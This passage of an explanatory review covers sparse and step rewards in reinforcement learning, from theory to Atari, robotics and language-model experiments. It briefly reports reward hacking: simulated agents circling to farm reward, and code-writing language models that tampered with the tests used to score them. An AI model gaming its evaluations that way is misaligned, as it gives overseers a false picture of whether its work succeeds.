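Without bounded coverability, learning from a final reward can take exponentially more rollouts than learning from step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks in which the agent already knows how actions change the state, and each reward is a simple function of a weighted sum of d features. The number of rollouts needed grows as d² when the agent receives a reward after each step, but when it receives only the total, any algorithm needs a number of rollouts exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy with probability 3/4.

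The proof shows that the second problem is as hard as a known search problem, the ReLU bandit. In the ReLU bandit, the agent guesses a direction in d-dimensional space and gets a reward of zero unless the guess points close enough to a hidden target. When d is large, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the target, so nearly every guess returns zero, as with the lock.

Adding two informative rewards can produce this situation. For example, let x measure how closely a guess matches the target, and suppose the first step's reward is x + max(0, x − 0.5) and the second step's is −x. Either reward alone is enough to tell which of two guesses is better. Their total is max(0, x − 0.5), which is zero for almost every guess.

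A final reward can also depend on every step succeeding, as the lock's does. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of past rollouts and cannot make new attempts. Ren and Xie prove that if the goal is to maximise a sum of step rewards, having only one label per rollout adds a factor of H that no method can avoid. If a rollout counts only when every step succeeds, the agent may need on the order of 2^H rollouts, even when the data cover each step well. In a million random attempts at the lock, the right digit appears at each position about half a million times, but the full code appears about once.

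Giving feedback more often may help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each rollout of H steps into m equal segments and compare two kinds of feedback on each segment. The agent receives either the sum of the segment's rewards or a thumbs up or down, where the log-odds of a thumbs up equal that sum. In both cases the agent tries to maximise the total reward, not the number of thumbs up.

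With binary feedback, dividing each rollout into more labeled segments greatly reduces regret. The upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(H · r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest reward for one step and m is the number of segments, and a lower bound shows that a factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the values used in the simulations, the factor is about 72 billion for a single label, 148 for five segments and 3.5 for 20. A good rollout with a total of 45 and an excellent one with a total of 50 both get a thumbs up almost every time, so a single label rarely distinguishes them. Shorter segments have smaller totals, so their labels vary more. Regret in the simulations also fell steeply as m increased.

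When feedback is the sum of rewards in each segment, dividing a rollout into more segments barely helps. The agent gets more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and these effects roughly cancel when the agent only needs to estimate the total reward for a whole rollout. These results suggest that frequent feedback helps mainly when each piece is a coarse judgement.

### How easy examples teach a procedure

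Most of these guarantees are for algorithms that explore deliberately, whereas language models usually learn by policy gradient. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy gradient on a task that rewards only the final answer. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, receives a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of n points each, and a starting point on one of the chains. It writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it reaches the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

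Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always give the answer in a single step. It can succeed by following the arrows one at a time, but other methods also earn nearly full reward. The reward therefore does not distinguish direct traversal from wandering back and forth on the right chain until the model happens to reach the end.

According to the main theorem, a policy gradient still learns to follow the arrows if enough training examples are easy. An example is easy if it starts within some fixed number of steps from the end, however long the chain is. If a share c of the examples are easy, each step follows an arrow with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time proportional to n²/(cε²). This holds from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training.

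If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in n. Rare success does not cause this, since a model that guesses is right half the time and almost every GRPO group therefore contains both right and wrong answers.

But these successes are mostly luck. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it had a 20% chance of jumping at each step, about half of its three-step attempts would avoid a jump, but only about one in 70,000 of its 50-step attempts would. The reward therefore barely depends on whether the model tends to follow the arrows when examples are long. It does depend on this when examples are short, and the model can use the same rule at every point of a longer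 chain.

The lock has no such rule, since knowing the last digit doesn't help an agent find the first. The agent could still learn the combination by starting with all but the last digit entered correctly and then moving the starting point back one digit at a time. Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly began half of their rollouts with the box already in the gripper.

The proof covers a single-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained on exact gradients. The model must begin with a slight preference for following arrows forwards over backwards, so the theorem describes how training amplifies a weak skill. The proof also requires every example to be either easy or hard, with none in between, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect is an artefact of the proof. They also found that easy examples helped language models on arithmetic problems.

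### Rising reward and a vanishing best answer

A model that starts with a useful skill can also lose it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's skill by the average number of samples it needs to produce a best answer, which they call its response coverage. They construct a task with a single prompt on which the base model needs at most six samples on average. They apply the basic policy gradient with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor sharing between tasks can cause a loss of skill.

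The expected reward rises at every step, but the best answer becomes less likely at first. Before the expected reward comes within ε of the maximum, the policy passes through a stage where the number of samples needed is exponential in 1/√ε. The gradient nearly vanishes at that stage, so training also takes exponentially long. Drawing a few answers from the untrained model and keeping the best would have solved the task immediately.

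A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.2, and an adequate answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.6. Many wrong answers, worth 0, share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.74. With one parameter per answer, each parameter changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the adequate one. An answer becomes more probable only if its parameter rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the parameters, which here rises at about 0.068. The best answer therefore loses probability from the first update, even though the average reward increases. In the theorem's task, this loss becomes exponentially large.

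The theorem requires a task with an adequate answer, one whose reward falls between the lowest and the highest. With one prompt and only the rewards 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability of a best answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. A binary reward therefore avoids this form of collapse on a single prompt, but updates from other prompts can still make that prompt's correct answers less likely.

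Penalising the policy for drifting from the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak enough for the policy to approach the maximum reward, but a penalty that weak has a strong corrective effect only after the best answer has become exponentially rare. Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if the reference copy is repeatedly reset to the latest policy. With a penalty of strength 1/η, each round, if solved exactly, multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The best answer has the largest multiplier, so its probability never falls. If the rounds are solved approximately, with small enough errors, the probability of a best answer stays at least half as large as in the base model for most prompts. Huang and colleagues also prove that training is efficient for models that adjust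 only a final layer on top of fixed features.

### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add intermediate rewards when final ones are too rare, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identify a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

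F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over a rollout through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(H−1)[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_(H−1))] = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions do not affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking does not change. The condition on final states matters because, if the potential is higher near the goal and a rollout stops at a time limit, a nonzero Φ(s_H) rewards the agent for ending close to the goal without reaching it.

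Under the dense lifting reward described earlier, the arm could collect reward by hovering next to the block. If the potential is minus the distance to the block and there is no discount, moving closer earns a reward, moving away loses the same amount, and hovering earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment.

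The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how fast an agent finds it. Without a discount, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t). In a policy gradient that credits each action with all later rewards, the potential therefore acts as a state-dependent baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO with one total reward per rollout gains nothing from shaping, because every rollout on a prompt has the same starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

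Shaping can help more when an agent looks only a few steps ahead. If Φ(s) equals the best return achievable from s, choosing the action with the highest expected immediate shaped reward is optimal. Finding such a potential requires knowing much of the solution in advance, so designers usually reward rough measures of progress instead. Rewards of this kind that lack the potential-based form have misled agents in practice.

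## Experiments in simulators and games

In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen tried to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A lap with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, which is rewarded, and then 60 metres back, which is not penalised. Riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is also physically very stable.

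OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the agent was supposed to finish the race quickly. DeepMind (2020) explains that the agent also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which made it optimal to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Circling let the boat keep collecting blocks until time ran out, instead of passing each one only once on the way to the finish.

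In both cases the agent maximised the reward its designers had written. Potential-based shaping without a discount would have given no net reward for either loop. In the bicycle task, for example, it would have subtracted reward for every metre the agent moved away from the goal. The same problem has appeared more recently in language models that write code, which have tampered with the tests used to score them.

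Rewarding the agent only at the goal would also have given it nothing for circling, but an untrained agent may never reach the goal. Much of the research in simulators has therefore kept the sparse reward and looked for better ways for agents to find it.

### Why random play rarely scores in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test case is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and avoids traps. The first reward is for reaching a key in the first room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to the key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a moving skull and up a third ladder. If a random player had a one in ten chance of completing each stage, it would reach the key in one attempt in 100,000, because the probabilities multiply. In the real game,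 random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps.

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that rare rewards are only part of the explanation. Even a random player leaves the first room once every few million steps, and training runs were long enough for this to happen many times. Later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, compared with an average human score of 4,753.

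### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

Adding a second reward for novelty can make an agent explore. In a small environment, the agent could count its visits to each state and receive a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Counting fails in a video game because most screens never repeat exactly.

Random network distillation, introduced by Burda and colleagues, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks, a target and a predictor. The target has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus at each step is the predictor's squared error on the current screen. This error is large on an unfamiliar screen and shrinks as the agent sees more screens like it. PPO trains the agent on both the game's rewards and the bonus.

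Earlier methods often trained a network to predict what would happen next and rewarded the agent for prediction errors. Such an agent could watch random events, such as static on a television, forever, because the network would never learn to predict them. The random target avoids this problem because its output depends only on the current screen, so the predictor can learn it.

Burda and colleagues tested the difference by changing only what the second network had to predict. When it predicted features of the next screen, the agent eventually moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the network could not predict which room would appear next. That agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. Agents that received only the novelty bonus still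 found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

The bonus did not teach the agent to plan far ahead. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player must save two keys for them and give up the immediate reward for opening others. The agent rarely did this. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over the skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed rare in its experience, which would have kept the bonus for them high. Like the boat, the agent was collecting an extra reward that no longer helped with the task.

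Results on other games were mixed. The bonus raised the score on Private Eye from 105 to 8,666, still far below the human average of 69,571, and earned no points on Pitfall. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training. On Montezuma's Revenge, an older method based on estimated visit counts did as well as the newer ones. On five of six hard games, agents with a bonus did about as well as agents that explored only by taking occasional random actions, and on easy games the bonuses usually lowered the score.

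This comparison is not entirely fair to random network distillation, because Ali Taïga and colleagues left out other parts of the original method that had improved its results and trained for about a tenth as long. It is still good evidence that success on Montezuma's Revenge does not predict success elsewhere. Researchers have continued to develop random network distillation. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), for example, also trains the target network instead of leaving it random.

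### Returning to a promising place before exploring

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the exploration by using one human demonstration that scored 71,500 points. They started the agent near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to match the score the demonstrator earned from that point on. Once at least 20% of rollouts did so, Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. At each stage, the agent had already learned to play most of what followed. On a toy problem in which any wrong action sends the agent back to the start, the method's training time grew with the square of the number of steps, while standard training time grew exponentially.

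The trained agent scored 74,500, but its average fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so it depended heavily on the game behaving as it had in training. The method also worked much worse on Gravitar and Pitfall.

Go-Explore finds its own demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the method, and Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) extended it in *First return, then explore*. They argue that earlier agents failed for two reasons. An agent could forget how to reach a promising area (detachment), or it could remember the way but fail to get there because it kept exploring as it went (derailment). For example, if an agent takes a random action 1% of the time and any random action is fatal, it would survive a 300-step return only about 5% of the time.

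The method keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse greyscale image and treats screens with identical images as one place, or cell. For each cell, the archive stores the best route found so far. The search repeatedly picks a cell, favouring promising ones, and restores the simulator to the saved state, so it cannot fail on the way back. From there it takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces the stored route to an old cell if it has found a better one.

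This search produces a list of actions, not a trained policy, and the list would fail if anything in the game changed. In a second phase, an agent learns from the best routes using a version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, while the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions. The table compares average scores on Montezuma's Revenge with this randomness switched on, using figures from Burda and colleagues, Salimans and Chen, and Ecoffet and colleagues.

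| Method | Average score | Help beyond the game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,497 | None |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Novelty bonus |
| Backward training | 10,000 | Human demonstration, saved states |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Saved states |
| Go-Explore, returning by its own play | 97,728 | Room, position, keys and level |
| Go-Explore with game information | 1,731,645 | Saved states, and room, position, keys and level |

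The last score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. Describing cells by room, position, keys and level raised the score about fortyfold, so these results depend heavily on what the designer supplies. Saved states are very useful but not essential, since the version that returned to a cell by playing its way there still scored 97,728.

A robot task gives clearer evidence that returning to earlier states before exploring is what matters. A simulated arm was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a visit-count bonus also found none and never learned to grasp the object reliably, although it used the same description of the state as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search used. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on all four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and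 the policies it trained from these solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

Go-Explore's search found routes with above-human scores in all 55 Atari games tested. DeepMind's Agent57 achieved a similar result at about the same time with a different method, though Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57 was tested with less randomness. Montezuma's Revenge has since become more a standard test for new methods than an unsolved problem.

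### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced Hindsight Experience Replay in 2017. It changes the goal after an attempt ends, whereas Go-Explore changes where the agent starts. If a robot arm pushes a box towards a target and the box stops 30 cm to the right, the attempt fails, but the same movements would have succeeded if the target had been there. The method stores the attempt twice, once with the original target and once with the box's final position as the target, and recalculates the reward for the second copy.

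The agent's network receives the goal as an input along with the state, so what it learns about one goal can help with others. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. An ordinary policy gradient cannot use the relabelled copies directly, because the agent was pursuing a different goal when it chose those actions.

With relabelling, DQN solved the bit-flipping puzzle described earlier for rows of up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion possible settings. Without relabelling, it solved rows of up to 13 bits. This is consistent with the lower bound for the combination lock because the agent can see its target row in the puzzle. It only has to learn how actions change bits, and every failed rollout contains examples of that. The lock's code is hidden, and relabelling a wrong code as correct would only teach the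 agent how to enter codes, which it can already do.

The three robot tasks were pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. Over five runs, the standard algorithm solved none of them. Adding a visit-count bonus helped somewhat, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. The best version used as goals four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same rollout, and only this version mastered sliding.

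Relabelling helped even when the target was always in the same place, although the arm learned faster with varied targets. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small errors added to the measured positions. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) also combined relabelling with a binary reward in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They varied 95 physical properties of the simulator, such as mass and friction, and the resulting policy could push a puck to its target on a real arm without further training.

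Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with several based on the distance between object and target. None of these worked on any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. One likely reason is that a distance reward differs from the test for success. Another is that it penalises an arm for moving the box the wrong way, so an arm that cannot yet control the box may learn not to touch it. The researchers saw this happen.

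A 2018 follow-up weakened that result. On a slightly different set of tasks, Plappert and colleagues found that an arm with relabelling could learn from distance rewards, though it still did better with binary ones. They suggest that binary rewards are simpler to predict, because the network only has to separate success from failure. Without relabelling, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from. Together, the two studies support binary rewards mainly for agents that have some way of producing successes.

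### Which tasks allow relabelling

Relabelling requires identifying a goal that the agent did achieve and calculating the reward it would have earned for that goal. Changing the goal also must not change how the environment behaves. Moving objects to target positions meets these conditions. Winning at chess does not, since a lost game can only be relabelled as achieving the goal of losing. A wrong answer of 54 to 7 × 8 can be relabelled as a correct answer to 6 × 9, but the working that produced it will rarely make sense as a solution to the second problem.

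Luck can also make relabelling misleading. Plappert and colleagues describe an action that moves the agent to a random place and ends the rollout. After relabelling, this action always looks perfect, because the place where the agent ended up becomes the goal. They had not seen this cause trouble in practice, but it could in a very random environment.

For relabelling to help, the achieved goals must also be close enough to the desired ones. If an arm never lifts a cube, its relabelled targets are all on the table, and it learns little about lifting from them. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), a robot learned to lift a cube slowly with relabelling, so the researchers added a dense reward for lifting. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2021) keeps the sparse reward but selects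 relabelled goals that lead the agent gradually towards the desired ones.

### Why win or loss was enough for AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin of victory. It started from random play and used no human games. A game can last hundreds of moves, so this reward is as sparse as many from which other agents failed to learn.

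AlphaZero could learn from win/loss rewards because it played against itself. Whenever a game has a winner, one side receives 1 and the other −1. Even two random players produce a winner in Go, so the program had successes to learn from in its first games. Its opponent improved as it did, so its success rate stayed near one half, where a win/loss result is most informative. An untrained program that played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results.

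One result is still very little information about a long game. AlphaZero gets more information from each game by searching. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which predicts the final result. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore hundreds of possible continuations and counts how often it tries each move. It tries moves that lead to better positions more often, so the counts are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities.

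Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts and its value estimate towards the game's result. A game with 80 positions provides 80 detailed targets for choosing moves, although it gives only one reward. The search depends on accurate value estimates, and training on final results keeps them accurate. Near the end of a game, the search can reach actual wins and losses. As the network learns to value these late positions, searches from earlier positions also become more reliable.

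AlphaZero needs the exact rules of the game to look ahead. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) removed this requirement by learning its own model of how each game works. The opponent is harder to do without, because in self-play it keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. A robot arm stacking blocks has no opponent, so its designer has to adjust the difficulty another way, for instance by choosing tasks that the arm completes about half the time.

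### Agents that start with no knowledge

Simulators allow unusually clean comparisons because a researcher can restore an exact state, change only the reward, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds. In practice, researchers often repeat an experiment only a few times. Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent their method was because one run took two weeks on 128 GPUs. Burda and colleagues found that an average over five runs differed greatly from a later average over ten. A change in their code may have contributed, but they also note that scores on Montezuma's Revenge depend heavily on discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

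Most of these agents also began with random networks. They had no prior information that a key opens a door or that a skull is dangerous, and their initial success rate was close to zero. A pretrained model may already solve some of its tasks before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model did. Novelty bonuses hurt performance on easy games, which suggests that a method that helps an agent that never succeeds may be a poor choice for one that sometimes does.

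A pretrained agent can also lose skills during further training. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty. Its experiments include pretrained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, which still receive the bonus from random network distillation.

Not all of these methods transfer to text. Restoring a saved state is easy for a language model, since it can continue from any partial answer. Exploring through random actions is harder, because a random word usually ruins a solution, while a random joystick movement still takes the character somewhere. A language model therefore has to explore mainly through answers it is already fairly likely to produce.

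## Language-model experiments where correct answers are rare

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known language model trained successfully with simple rewards. DeepSeek-AI scored the model's answers with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model, for example by running its code against tests.

The model's starting accuracy of 15.6% on competition problems explains much of this result. At that rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. Pretraining on human writing, which includes a lot of worked mathematics, gave the model the early successes that AlphaZero got by playing against itself.

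Models often fail to produce a single correct answer to a training problem, even after many attempts. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) had two models answer each of about 14,000 mathematics problems 32 times. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave no correct answer to 46.6% of them, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gave none to 25.8%. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem would fail all 32 times about half the time, so these failures do not prove that the success rate is zero. But even at 2%, about 85% of GRPO groups of eight answers would contain only wrong ones, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

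### A search task that blocked four methods

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this barrier on a task whose difficulty they could control. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten nodes each meeting at the centre. It must write the path from the centre to a given end point, and it earns a reward only if the whole path is right. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without a mistake would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not reliably do even that, since it earned no reward during training.

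The experiments compared four methods, three of which should cope better with rare success than plain reinforcement learning. The plain method, Dr. GRPO, is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and it failed as expected.

VinePPO is designed to credit individual steps of an answer. It completes the answer several times from the points before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in success rate. On this task every completion failed, so the success rate never changed and no step received credit. The method produces a dense reward only when some completions succeed.

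A related method, which rewards progress, uses a second model as a helper to complete partial answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs. At least half of the steps then received nonzero credit, but the model being trained still solved none of the graphs and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from that model for the credit to be useful.

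The last method rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, which should encourage varied answers. But when nearly every attempt fails, it gives the failures very large negative weights. These updates also drove the model towards repeating characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero. All four methods solved a smaller star with three branches of three nodes, where the model's initial success rate was about 20%.

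Changes to the method had not worked, but Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large stars from final rewards alone when half of the training examples were stars with five branches of five nodes. This result fits the proof that easy examples can teach a rule that also works on long ones.

Some easier examples did not help. When the easier stars had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection and never learned to turn back from a dead end. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed all three easier kinds with the large stars in equal shares, and the model learned to solve everything. So a designer may not need to know in advance which easy examples are useful, at least on a task where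 all the examples require related skills.

### Partial credit

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) overcame the lack of correct answers by changing the reward for part of the training. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010, into a small programming language. Each program controls a factory that reads and paints coloured tapes carried by robots, and it must accept some robots and reject others. In one family of puzzles, it must accept every robot whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours. The researchers invented the language and the puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

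The model learned nothing from a binary reward for passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share at first, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. A program can pass many tests and still be far from a solution. For example, a factory program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct.

Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set. They call the jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after long training. The slope p(1 − p) also predicts a plateau followed by a steep rise for any binary reward that starts from rare success, so the shape of the curve is not evidence of a sudden insight. Each training step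 sampled 768 programs, so at a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would contain at least one success, which is enough for the rate to rise slowly.

Partial credit did not work on every family. On a harder one, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

Clay and colleagues gave partial credit in their film-quotation task by using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A nearly correct quotation scores better than an unrelated sentence. The small model that started at about 0.5% reached only 10% with a binary reward but nearly 50% with edit distance. Models that already produced the quotation often did better with the binary reward, probably because edit distance gives a near miss almost as much reward as the exact words.

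They also trained a model on a single competition problem, with a second model giving credit for five intermediate results. Its rate of correct answers rose from 4% to 92%, but only to 10% under a binary reward. They conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. But their successes started from rates of about 0.5% and 4%, which are low but not negligible. When they trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct solution beforehand, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it gave no correct answer in 128 samples. This case is unusual because the earlier training had suppressed the answer. The Manufactoria experiment is better evidence that partial credit can help a model that starts with no observed successes.

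### When easy problems get in the way

Most mathematics problems do not come with a set of tests to pass or a family of smaller versions. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 long attempts, and trained on 256 of them. Before this training, the model still solved these problems occasionally, in 0.57% of attempts in the paper's main evaluation.

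Common ways of encouraging exploration did not help. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens, made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training directly on pass@k made results worse. That objective gives some of the credit to wrong answers to encourage variety, which narrows the gap between them and right answers when right answers are already scarce.

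POPE gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. For each problem, POPE tests openings of different lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the training prompts for hard problems include the opening. The model learns only from its own continuations and is never trained to reproduce the human text. Salimans and Chen used a human demonstration in a similar way in Montezuma's Revenge, but they moved the starting point back in stages, while POPE uses one fixed opening for each problem.

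The table gives success rates on the hard problems when the prompt contains no help. Qu and colleagues compared training with and without partial solutions, and with different numbers of easy problems mixed in.

| Training set | One attempt | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% |
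| Hard and 256 easy problems, partial solutions | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, partial solutions | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Without partial solutions, adding 1,000 easy problems removed most of the gain in single-attempt success. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which policy gradients tend to keep improving tasks that already produce rewards at the expense of those that do not. This may happen because the slope p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a problem with a 30% success rate, typical of their easy set, but only about 0.006 for one at 0.57%. When both kinds of problem change the same parameters, the easy ones have far more influence.

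These scores are on the training problems, so they partly measure how well the model learned those particular answers. The benefit was smaller on new problems. When training included 1,000 easy problems, partial solutions made almost no difference to single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (62.0% against 61.9%). On HMMT, a harder competition, they raised it from 37.0% to 40.5%. The easy problems were the main reason AIME accuracy rose to about 62% from 49.6%, the score after training on hard problems alone.

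Practicing with the opening of a solution can help a model that later receives no part of the solution. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often goes back over earlier steps while it reasons, and so learns to succeed from points before the end of the opening. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. It then did better on prompts with partial solutions and worse on prompts without them, as their explanation predicts. After training to imitate complete human solutions, the model succeeded in only 2.0% of its attempts at the hard problems.

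### Why the studies disagree about easy problems

Easy examples fixed the training problem in the graph experiment but hindered training in the mathematics experiment. Much of the difference probably depends on whether the same method solves both the easy and hard problems. A star with 25 branch nodes requires the same search as one with 100, and a model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on the smaller stars solved about 65% of the larger ones. Two competition mathematics problems, by contrast, may have only a numerical answer in common.

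Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on puzzles about finding a sequence of colours. The model solved nearly all of the final puzzles when the intermediate ones involved recognising colour patterns, but its pass rate stayed low when they treated the colours as digits of a binary number.

Qu and colleagues trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. They varied how similar the easy problem's wording was to the hard one's, while keeping its difficulty the same. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a related one did much less harm. (According to the paper's text, the related problem helped slightly, but according to a figure caption, learning was slower than with the hard problem alone.) The easy problem took up the same share of training in both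 cases, so interference must depend on what it teaches and not only on how many attempts it uses.

The effect of adding easier examples also depends on the starting model. On the large stars, the model never succeeded without them, so adding them could not disrupt any progress. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved a few of its hard problems by chance and could learn from them directly, reaching 13.6% without easy problems. Adding easy problems then competed with learning that was already working. A mixture might have done better in the mathematics experiment if the model had been unable to solve any of the hard problems, provided that some of the easy ones taught a relevant method.

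Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open whether their advice to include problems of every available difficulty applies to mathematics or code. The POPE results are a reason to doubt that the advice applies to a large collection of unrelated problems.

### Learning from wrong answers

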